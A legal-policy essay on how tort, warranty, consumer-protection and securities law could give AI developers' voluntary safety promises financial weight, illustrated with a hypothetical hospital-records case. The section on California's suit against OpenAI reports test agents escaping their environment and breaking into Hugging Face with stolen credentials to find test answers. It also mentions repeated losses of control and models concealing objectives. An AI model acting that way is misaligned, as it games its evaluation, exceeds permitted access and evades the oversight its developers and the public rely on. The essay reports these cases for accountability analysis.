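# Liability for AI developers and the financial weight of voluntary safety claims

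## What a voluntary safety claim is and how civil liability works

A voluntary safety claim is a public statement that an AI developer makes, without being legally required to, about how safe its models are or what it will do to keep them safe. Developers are the companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; deployers are the businesses and people who use those models. Most safety claims concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A typical claim is a promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if it fails the tests.

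Civil liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm done to someone else. Much of it falls under tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Although courts rarely order a company to keep a promise it made to the public, they do order companies to pay the people they injure. A developer therefore has a reason to keep a safety promise if it expects to pay for the harm that results from breaking it.

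### Pledges, frameworks, reports and talk

Pledges to governments are the vaguest of the written promises. In July 2023 seven American companies agreed to eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration, and in September the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories. In the pledges, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise internal and external red-teaming (having people attack a model to find out what it can be made to do) and a public report for every significant new release. They do not say how long the testing will last or what result would stop a release. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. An AP report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), pointed out that nobody had settled who would audit the technology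 or hold the companies accountable. The signatories meant the pledges to last until regulation covered the same issues, and set no procedure for amending them.

The pledges that sixteen companies made around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 go further. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons, so a signatory can change its thresholds and still honour the pledge.

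A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis by Williams and Freund. Frameworks are much more specific than pledges. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas of capability that the company tracks, including biological and chemical capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version in force since July 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and names the officers who approve it.

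The company that writes a framework can also rewrite it. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to elect some of the directors. The company has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic lists five versions with effective dates between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of those revisions tightened the policy: the one of 29 April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. (California and the European Union now require some documents of this kind, and OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate one for legal compliance, leaving its voluntary framework to go beyond the law.)

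Model reports are even more specific, because they describe particular models on a particular date. Developers publish system cards when they release a model, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of numbered claims, such as the claim that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low. Executives can revise their view in the next report, but they cannot change what the company told the public in August about the models it was running then, so a report is easier to prove false than a plan.

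Companies also make statements about safety in advertising, interviews, testimony to legislators and filings for investors, and these vary enormously in precision. The website of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company as dedicated to building AI that is "steerable, interpretable and safe", and no test could show that sentence to be untrue. On the same site, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists voluntary actions that the company has taken, which an outsider could at least try to check. Some statements are warnings. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose existential risks. The speaker can say something different the following week, and usually nobody records the changes.

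### How Anthropic weakened a commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0. Earlier versions had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes that language. The more demanding safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy also adds a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

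Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on every developer, so if one company stops while less careful rivals carry on, the rivals set the pace and the careful company loses its influence. Williams and Freund largely accept this, after a first reaction they call "rather negative". They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they regret the loss of a tripwire, because deploying a model in breach of the old commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and explains the decision to go ahead will not.

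A weaker promise does not always mean weaker conduct, either. Nine months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had made no binding promise to do so, and it can end the pause when it likes.

OpenAI has also loosened its framework. It had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

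A company loses some trust when it rewrites a document in this way. The rewrite does not by itself expose the company to a tort suit, because a tort suit requires an injury and changing a document injures nobody.

### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises two weeks of outside testing before it releases a model. It stops after one week, saving $5 million, and releases the model. The release carries a 20% chance that an AI agent run by one of the developer's customers will destroy the records of ten hospitals, at a cost of $40 million per hospital. The second week of testing would have had a 30% chance of catching the fault. The hospitals are not customers of the developer and have never signed anything with it.

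If the developer would have fixed any fault it caught, the second week would have cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 14%. With a $400 million loss at stake, skipping that week saved the developer $5 million and cost the hospitals an average of $24 million (6% of $400 million). Without liability, the developer has no financial reason to consider the hospitals' loss.

### What an injured person has to prove

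To win an ordinary tort suit, a plaintiff has to establish four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law puts everyone under a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, customer or not, so the hospitals' lack of a contract matters less than one might expect.

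Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. The hospitals would argue that a reasonable developer would have finished the testing. The broken promise may support that argument, but it is not itself the breach, because a company can promise more or less than reasonable care requires.

The hospitals will have trouble proving causation. They have to show that the breach led to their loss, and the standard in a civil case is normally "more likely than not". The developer will reply that the second week would probably have missed the fault anyway, which is correct if the chance of finding it was 30%. The developer can also blame others, because the agent belonged to a customer, perhaps ran on a third company's servers, and acted on some user's instructions. A court can divide responsibility among all of them, or can decide that someone's misuse of the model was so unforeseeable that the developer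 owes nothing.

Damage is the loss itself. If the loss, which has a 20% chance of happening, never happens, no hospital has a claim, even though the developer broke its promise. If it does happen, the hospitals should still expect a dispute over whether lost data counts as property damage or only as financial loss, which tort law protects against much more narrowly.

Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to frontier models. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on general-purpose models in 2024. Plaintiffs have since begun to sue, and in August 2026 Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen suits against OpenAI, with allegations that include wrongful death.

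### Three standards of liability

Negligence is the default standard, and the four elements above describe it. The developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. It focuses on what was wrong with the product rather than how the company behaved. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the standard as a mixture, closer to negligence in some American states than in others, though lawyers often call it strict. Product liability applies to an AI model only if a court or legislature treats the model as a product.

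Under full strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule only to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add more. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to add AI under current law, at least if they see the technology as socially useful.

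The choice of standard could decide the hospitals' case. In negligence, they must show that the missing week of testing caused their loss, and they fail because of the 30% figure. Under strict liability, they need only show that the model caused it, so nobody has to guess what the second week would have found.

### Damages, penalties and regulation

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the loss, here $40 million for each hospital. If the defendant behaved recklessly or worse, a court may add punitive damages to punish it and deter others. A company owes civil penalties to the government for breaking a statute or regulation, and can owe them even if nobody was harmed.

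Those penalties usually belong to regulation, in which officials set rules in advance and check that companies follow them. In tort, a court judges a company's conduct after harm has occurred. Van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in waiting. Legislatures don't have to predict which precautions a fast-moving technology will need, and lobbyists find it harder to win over fifty states' courts than one agency. But tort also has serious drawbacks. A case can take years, and most cases settle before a judge has clarified the law. When a harm such as election interference is spread thinly over millions of people, it may leave nobody with a claim worth bringing. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they recommend both for AI, as in most dangerous industries, with tort filling the gap until the regulation exists.

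### When a promise has financial weight

A safety claim has financial weight if breaking it raises the developer's expected costs by more than breaking it saves. The expected cost is:

*chance of harm × chance of being sued and losing × collectable sum + penalties*

The test compares two such figures, one for a developer that keeps its promise and one for a developer that breaks it. In the hospital example, the saving is $5 million. The answer depends heavily on the rule.

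Suppose that the developer pays damages only if it broke the promise, and that it can pay in full. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost in court of $80 million (20% of $400 million) multiplied by the chance of being sued and losing. This expected cost exceeds $5 million when that chance is above 6.25%, or one in sixteen.

Now suppose the developer must pay whenever its model causes the damage. The chance of disaster is 14% even after two full weeks of testing, so the developer expects to owe up to $56 million whether or not it keeps its promise. Breaking the promise adds only the remaining $24 million, again multiplied by the chance of being sued and losing. That chance has to reach about 21% before the developer has a financial reason to keep the promise.

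A rule that spares careful developers therefore requires a lower chance of the hospitals winning to give the promise weight. Negligence is the obvious rule of this type, but the hospitals struggle to prove causation under it, and their chance of winning might not reach even the required one in sixteen. Strict liability requires a chance more than three times as high but makes that chance far easier to reach. Penalties avoid the difficulty because they can apply before any harm occurs. A fine of more than $5 million that the developer is certain to pay gives the promise weight on its own.

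These calculations use the true odds, but a developer acts on the odds it believes. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a version of the winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to release are those that most underestimate their own risks. If the developer in the example thinks the chance of disaster is 1% rather than 20%, its expected bill is at most $4 million, even if it is sure to lose every suit and pay in full, so it will skip the second week.

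## Suing over the promise itself: warranty, deception and assumed duties

In some lawsuits, the plaintiff's complaint is that a company did not live up to its claims about safety. American law has five main suits of this kind. Customers can sue for breach of an express warranty or for misrepresentation. Strangers can sometimes sue over a duty the company took on by promising to protect them. Public officials can sue over statements that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over statements that mislead people who buy shares.

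### Words definite enough to be false

In almost any of these suits, the developer's lawyers will argue that the statement was too vague to be false. Courts throw out claims based on puffery, meaning general praise that no reasonable person would take as fact. Amodei's phrase "steerable, interpretable and safe" is probably puffery, while a claim that outsiders tested a model for two weeks is specific enough to be false. A lot of what developers publish falls in between. Anthropic, for instance, describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and a plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that it was not working towards them.

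Defense lawyers will also argue that a promise about the future is not a statement of fact. A company that promises two weeks of testing and later changes its mind has broken its promise, but it did not lie when it made it. A plaintiff suing for deception over the promise alone usually has to prove that the company never meant to keep it.

The developer in the hospital example may well have meant to keep its promise. But suppose the promise was still on its website on the day of release. Customers who read it then would have assumed the testing had taken place, and the developer knew it hadn't. The developer could have corrected the page first, but that would have meant telling its customers about the missing week of testing.

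### What customers can recover

Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose sales rules almost every state has adopted, a seller gives an express warranty by making a factual statement or promise about the goods that becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to use the word "warranty", and the buyer does not have to prove carelessness or dishonesty. Courts disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the statement. Some presume that a seller's public statements are part of the deal, while others want evidence that the buyer knew about them. A buyer who wins recovers the difference between the goods' actual value and their value had the statement been true, plus further losses that the breach caused.

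The Code covers goods, but customers reach most frontier models over the internet, which looks more like a service. A court might still apply the same rules by analogy. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would give people a federal warranty claim against AI developers. Contract terms are a bigger obstacle to warranty claims. A seller cannot easily disclaim an express warranty, because courts ignore a disclaimer that contradicts it. But the seller can write that the signed contract is the whole agreement, which tends to exclude statements on its website, and it can cap the damages.

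The hospitals bought nothing from the developer, so they can sue for breach of warranty only where state law lets non-buyers enforce one. The Code offers states three versions of that rule, and only the broadest covers an organisation whose property is damaged, so in most states only the developer's customer can sue. The customer might try to recover whatever it has to pay the hospitals, but warranty damages depend on what would have happened if the statement had been true, and the second week of testing would probably have missed the fault. The customer may therefore recover only the difference in value between a model tested for one week and a model tested for two. Even if the court awards more, a contract that caps damages at, say, $2 million leaves the developer $3 million better off for having skipped the second week.

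A tort claim for misrepresentation suits the customer better. The customer has to prove that the developer knowingly or carelessly made a false statement of fact, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. But the court then asks what the customer would have done if it had known the truth, which is a more favourable comparison. If the customer would never have let the agent near hospital records without the full two weeks of testing, the 30% figure no longer matters. Contractual caps are also a weaker defence against deliberate fraud, and a court can add punitive damages.

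### Strangers who never read the promise

The hospitals did not rely on the promise, because they never saw it. Some courts will allow a claim if someone else relied on it and the plaintiff was hurt as a result. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), officials in several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator and left out the accusations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a student there said that he assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the people who wrote the references, although she had never seen them, because the new school had trusted them. Similarly, the developer vouched for its model, a customer believed it, and the customer's agent destroyed the hospitals' records. However, the California court limited its rule to cases with a foreseeable risk of physical injury, and it is debatable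 whether deleting a patient's records creates one.

The other possibility is an assumed duty, a duty of care that someone takes on by offering protection nobody required of them. Most states draw the rule from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service for another party and should recognise that a third person's safety or property depends on it. The third person can sue for physical harm if the work was careless and at least one of three further conditions holds:

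- the carelessness increased the risk
- the defendant had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim
- somebody relied on the undertaking.

The usual compensatory damages follow. Purely financial losses do not count.

A developer has several answers to this. It can say that testing its own model is not a service to anyone else, to which the hospitals would reply that its customers would otherwise have to test the model themselves. It can say that a promise alone is not an undertaking, a question that divides the courts. That argument is weaker here because the developer had started the testing. (Where courts accept it, a company that never starts the promised tests is safer than one that abandons them halfway.)

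The increased-risk condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. In *Myers v. United States* (1994), a case about federal mine inspections, the court of appeals compared the risk after careless inspections with the risk if nobody had inspected. By that measure, one week of testing left no hospital worse off than no testing would have.

So the hospitals again have to prove reliance. Their best evidence would be an email showing that the customer dropped its own safety review because the developer had promised an outside one. They would then have to prove that the dropped review would have caught the fault or, better, that the customer would not have used the agent if it had known about the missing week.

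A developer that keeps its promise owes nothing on this ground, so the one-in-sixteen threshold applies again. The threshold is low, but the hospitals must win all of several arguments. If the only two in doubt were whether the developer assumed a duty and whether lost data is physical harm, and the hospitals had an independent one-in-four chance on each, their overall chance would be one in sixteen.

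### Deceiving the public

Public officials don't have to prove reliance. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and only the commission (the FTC) can enforce it. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, even if nobody believed it or lost money.

The FTC's weakness is its limited power to collect money. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's usual way of recovering consumers' money in court. If the FTC caught the developer in the hospital example, the most likely result would be an order not to repeat the deception.

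State laws modelled on section 5 are tougher. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, filed its case on 1 June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Four of the ten counts are for deceptive and unfair practices and one is for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. If that succeeds, executives will have a personal reason to be careful about what their companies promise.

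Many states also let private individuals sue, though what they can recover may be limited. California's Unfair Competition Law lets anyone sue who has lost money or property through an unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practice. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who is suing under this law, as well as for negligence and on other grounds, over the behaviour of a ChatGPT user who she says was stalking her. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under this law, but they can get an injunction and restitution, which returns money that the defendant took from them. The developer took no money from the hospitals, so it would not owe them restitution.

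### California v. OpenAI

The largest test so far of whether safety claims can be deceptive began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit grew out of an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was testing got out of the test environment. KQED reported that, by OpenAI's account, the models inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, and Alabama issued a subpoena, announced in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

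The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room to add up to a hundred more. Its deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances to the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that the company instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

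The state also alleges that the incident was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported that the company had published only 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, though the two figures may cover different kinds of event. The state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about.

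The state makes two legal claims based on these facts. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI's practices were unfair and unlawful and that its statements misled the public. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community depends on, in this case computers connected to the internet. The state seeks an order to stop the unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants the court to make OpenAI abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger.

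OpenAI has so far responded in a press statement, quoted by Smalley. The company says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and set up a framework for disclosing further incidents. It also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The statement mostly defends what OpenAI did after the attack, but the deception claim concerns what the company said before it. Those earlier statements could still be false even if rivals have the same problem.

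No court has ruled on any of this. The state's strongest evidence of deception is the specific assurances. "Constant oversight" is hard to reconcile with a company learning about its own attack from the victim, whereas a court could easily dismiss "appropriate safeguards" as puffery. OpenAI may argue that statements about its research are not advertising and that the First Amendment protects them. Nike made a similar argument when an activist sued it over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that a company's factual statements about its own operations, aimed at potential customers, can be commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is misleading. The ruling helps anyone suing over a safety framework in California.

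The nuisance claim is less predictable. In 2017, California's Court of Appeal upheld one against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioid marketing. The claim is useful to the state because it rests mainly on OpenAI's conduct, so it could survive even if a judge decided that every safety statement was puffery.

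### Counting violations

Each violation could cost OpenAI up to $5,000, or $2,500 for each of the two defendants. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| a misleading statement (assuming ten) | 10 | $50,000 |
| a loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| a copy of a misleading document (using the number from the Johnson & Johnson case below) | 241,630 | $1.2 billion |
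| a person who read a misleading statement (assuming a million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts have no single method for counting violations. They consider the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the state had sued the company over deceptive instructions and marketing for pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted individual communications, such as each instruction leaflet or brochure sent out, and found 275,195 violations. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalty was about $344 million. The Court of Appeal accepted the method but removed the sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because nobody had proved what was said in them. That left 241,630 violations and a penalty of about $302 million.

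Violations are easier to count for a safety framework on a website than for a conversation, because the text is fixed and the company probably has records of visits to the page. But California would still have to persuade the court that a page visit resembles a leaflet packed with a medical device. *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979) helps the state somewhat, since the court was willing to count the people who read or responded to a newspaper advertisement. Judges also have to weigh the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's wealth, so they can accept a very high count and still set a small penalty for each violation.

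In the hospital example, a court that counted a blog post as one violation would fine the developer at most $2,500. If California were certain to sue and win that maximum for each violation, the court would have to count more than 2,000 violations for the penalty to exceed the $5 million saving. If the chance of that happening were only 10%, it would have to count more than 20,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the saving. Unlike the hospitals, however, California could sue even if no disaster occurred.

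### Misleading investors

Investors can sue a company whose false statements about safety inflated its share price. Until recently this hardly mattered for the specialist AI developers, since they were all private. But SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its filing in June (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026) but has since delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

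A company that sells shares to the public must register them in a document called an S-1. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can sue over any important false statement in the final version. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they read the document. They can recover the fall in the share price from what they paid, or from the offering price if they paid more. Investors can sue over a company's other statements, including blog posts and interviews, under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they relied on the statement. Courts presume reliance for shares traded on an efficient market, on the theory that the price reflects what the company has said. The rule also covers private share sales, so it already applies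 to OpenAI's fundraising, though private investors must prove reliance directly.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers on its cover page to the company's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The filing explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Either statement would give an investor little basis for a lawsuit, since the commitment is vague and the duty to balance leaves the directors wide discretion.

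The warnings inside the filing are much more specific. Nolan reported that Anthropic tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. These disclosures work as a disclaimer, because investors who have read them can hardly claim they didn't know a model might misbehave. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing still plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If so, understating the danger exposes Anthropic to suits, while saying little about what it would sacrifice for safety leaves investors with fewer promises to sue over.

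Even a warning can mislead investors if it describes a risk as something that might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, on this ground, because it had repeated general warnings about privacy failures after discovering a serious one in its Google+ social network. A developer that warned of possible loss of control while knowing of actual incidents would face the same argument. A 1995 statute gives forecasts extra protection if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but it does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering.

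Suppose the developer in the hospital example is a listed company and told its investors that it had completed the two weeks of testing. The agent destroys the records, the truth about the testing comes out, and investors lose $500 million that they can trace to the false statement. With a 20% chance of disaster, the expected cost of the lie is $100 million multiplied by the chance that the investors sue and win. If that chance is above 5%, the expected cost exceeds the $5 million saving. Investors are also better placed to sue than the hospitals, because they don't have to show what the second week would have found, only that the developer lied about it and that the share price fell when the lie was discovered.

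The money would go to the investors, not the hospitals. Legal scholars have also long criticised these suits because the company pays, which means its current shareholders are largely compensating other shareholders, some of whom are the same people. The suits compensate people poorly, but they still give the company a reason to tell the truth about its testing. However, the developer could satisfy securities law by announcing that it had stopped testing after one week, which would leave the hospitals in just as much danger.

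## Using safety commitments to set the standard of care in negligence

In a negligence suit, a plaintiff can use a safety claim as evidence of what reasonable care required, even if nobody relied on the claim. In the hospital example, the broken promise shows that the developer knew about the danger and considered two weeks of outside testing practical. It also suggests that the developer once thought the testing was worth its cost, though the developer may reply that it made the promise for publicity. The jury then has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have done the second week of testing.

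### What other developers do

Lawyers often start with custom, meaning what companies in the same business normally do. If most frontier developers give outside testers two weeks with a model, a developer that gives them only one looks careless. A jury can still excuse the developer, perhaps because its model was much weaker than the others.

A company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The crews would have taken the tugs into harbour had they heard the forecasts broadcast by radio, but neither tug had a working set, and only one tug company had a policy of fitting them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that radios were cheap and useful and that "a whole calling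 may have unduly lagged" in adopting them.

One of OpenAI's replies to California is that the state has singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified. The ruling weakens that reply, which would not be a defence on its own in a negligence suit. When developers loosen their frameworks one after another, they remove some of the evidence of good custom, but under the ruling a court can still find the new custom careless.

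The law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. That could give industry custom much more weight, because in medical malpractice most courts let the profession's normal practice define reasonable care. A developer that tested as little as its rivals might then avoid liability.

### The NIST framework

Courts also admit voluntary standards as evidence. The obvious one for AI is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and advises companies to have independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system, help test it.

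A developer that had ignored all of the framework's advice would have to explain why. But the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept and does not specify how long testing should last. The developer in the hospital example could show that it brought in outsiders and measured the risks, and claim to have followed the advice. The developer's own promise would help the hospitals more because it contains a number.

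### A company's own rules

Courts disagree about how much a company's departure from its own policy proves. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court ruled that the jury should have seen the police department's safety rules for emergency driving. The rules were evidence of what due care required, though not conclusive evidence.

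Indiana's courts are more cautious. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the standard is what a reasonable store would do, whatever Wal-Mart believed, and that a company may choose rules stricter than the law requires. The court wanted companies to be able to follow best practices without those practices becoming legal duties.

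New York goes further and excludes some internal rules altogether. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on a woman in the audience, who argued that the opera house had broken its own policy of having ushers guide people with flashlights. The state's highest court held that the policy demanded more than reasonable care, so breaking it was not evidence of negligence.

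Those cases involved manuals written for staff. The hospitals could argue that a published promise deserves more weight because customers and officials plan around it. A developer's wording would also matter. Anthropic's description of its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" would help it argue that missing one does not show carelessness. Under New York's approach, a court must determine how much care was reasonable before it can decide whether to admit the promise as evidence.

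### The Hand formula

Judge Hand proposed a way of working that out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, the comparison becomes:

*cost of the precaution < reduction in probability × loss*

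If the left side is smaller, a company that skips the precaution is careless.

In the hospital example, the second week of testing would have cost $5 million and prevented an average loss of $24 million. Skipping it was therefore careless, whether or not the developer had promised it.

Suppose instead that the developer had promised three weeks and skipped only the third. After two weeks, the chance of disaster is 14%. If a third week had a 5% chance of catching the fault, it would prevent an average loss of $2.8 million, less than its $5 million cost. Reasonable care would not have required the third week, and a New York court could keep the promise from the jury.

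The developer has a better argument for skipping the second week of testing if it can show that the delay would have hurt other people, because the cost of a precaution includes what the public loses by it. If a week without the model would have cost its users $20 million, the total cost of testing was $25 million, and skipping it was just about reasonable.

Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and in real cases the probability of disaster is not a known figure like 20%. For a new model, the best estimates of that probability may be in the developer's own risk reports and test results, which gives the hospitals another reason to demand those documents.

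### Careless but not liable

The hospitals can win all of these arguments and still lose the case on causation, because the second week had only a 30% chance of catching the fault.

The threshold for carelessness is much lower than the threshold for causation. Suppose a developer skipped a promised week of testing that would have cost $5 million, and the expected loss from a fault was $80 million. Skipping the week was careless if testing had more than a 6.25% chance of catching the fault ($5 million divided by $80 million). A court would find that skipping it caused the loss only if that chance was above 50%. If the chance is between those figures, the developer can carelessly break its promise every time and never pay damages for it.

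Courts sometimes relax the rule when the defendant's carelessness is also the reason evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The hospitals could make the same argument about the second week of testing that was never done.

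Unlike a drowning, a test can be repeated. If the developer kept the model, new teams who did not know what had gone wrong could each test it for a week. The results would help the hospitals if most teams found the fault, but in this example only three in ten would.

The hospitals might do better to base their claim on a different precaution. Suppose that, for $1 million, the developer could have stopped its agents from deleting records without a person's approval, and that this would have had a 90% chance of preventing the disaster. Leaving out this precaution was careless and probably caused the loss. The hospitals would win, but the broken promise about testing would add little to their case.

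### Paying for a lost chance

Some courts let medical patients recover damages for the lost chance of a better outcome, treating that loss as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a man who then had a 37.5% chance of survival. Although the man would probably have died anyway, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an award of 37.5% of the damages for his death, or $328,125 out of $875,000.

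On the same principle, each hospital would recover 30% of its $40 million loss, or $12 million. The developer would owe $120 million if the disaster happened. With a 20% chance of disaster, its expected cost is $24 million, which equals the average harm it caused by skipping the week. The promise would have financial weight if the hospitals' chance of suing and winning was above about 21%. That threshold is higher than the one in sixteen that applies when the developer pays in full, but the hospitals would no longer lose automatically on causation.

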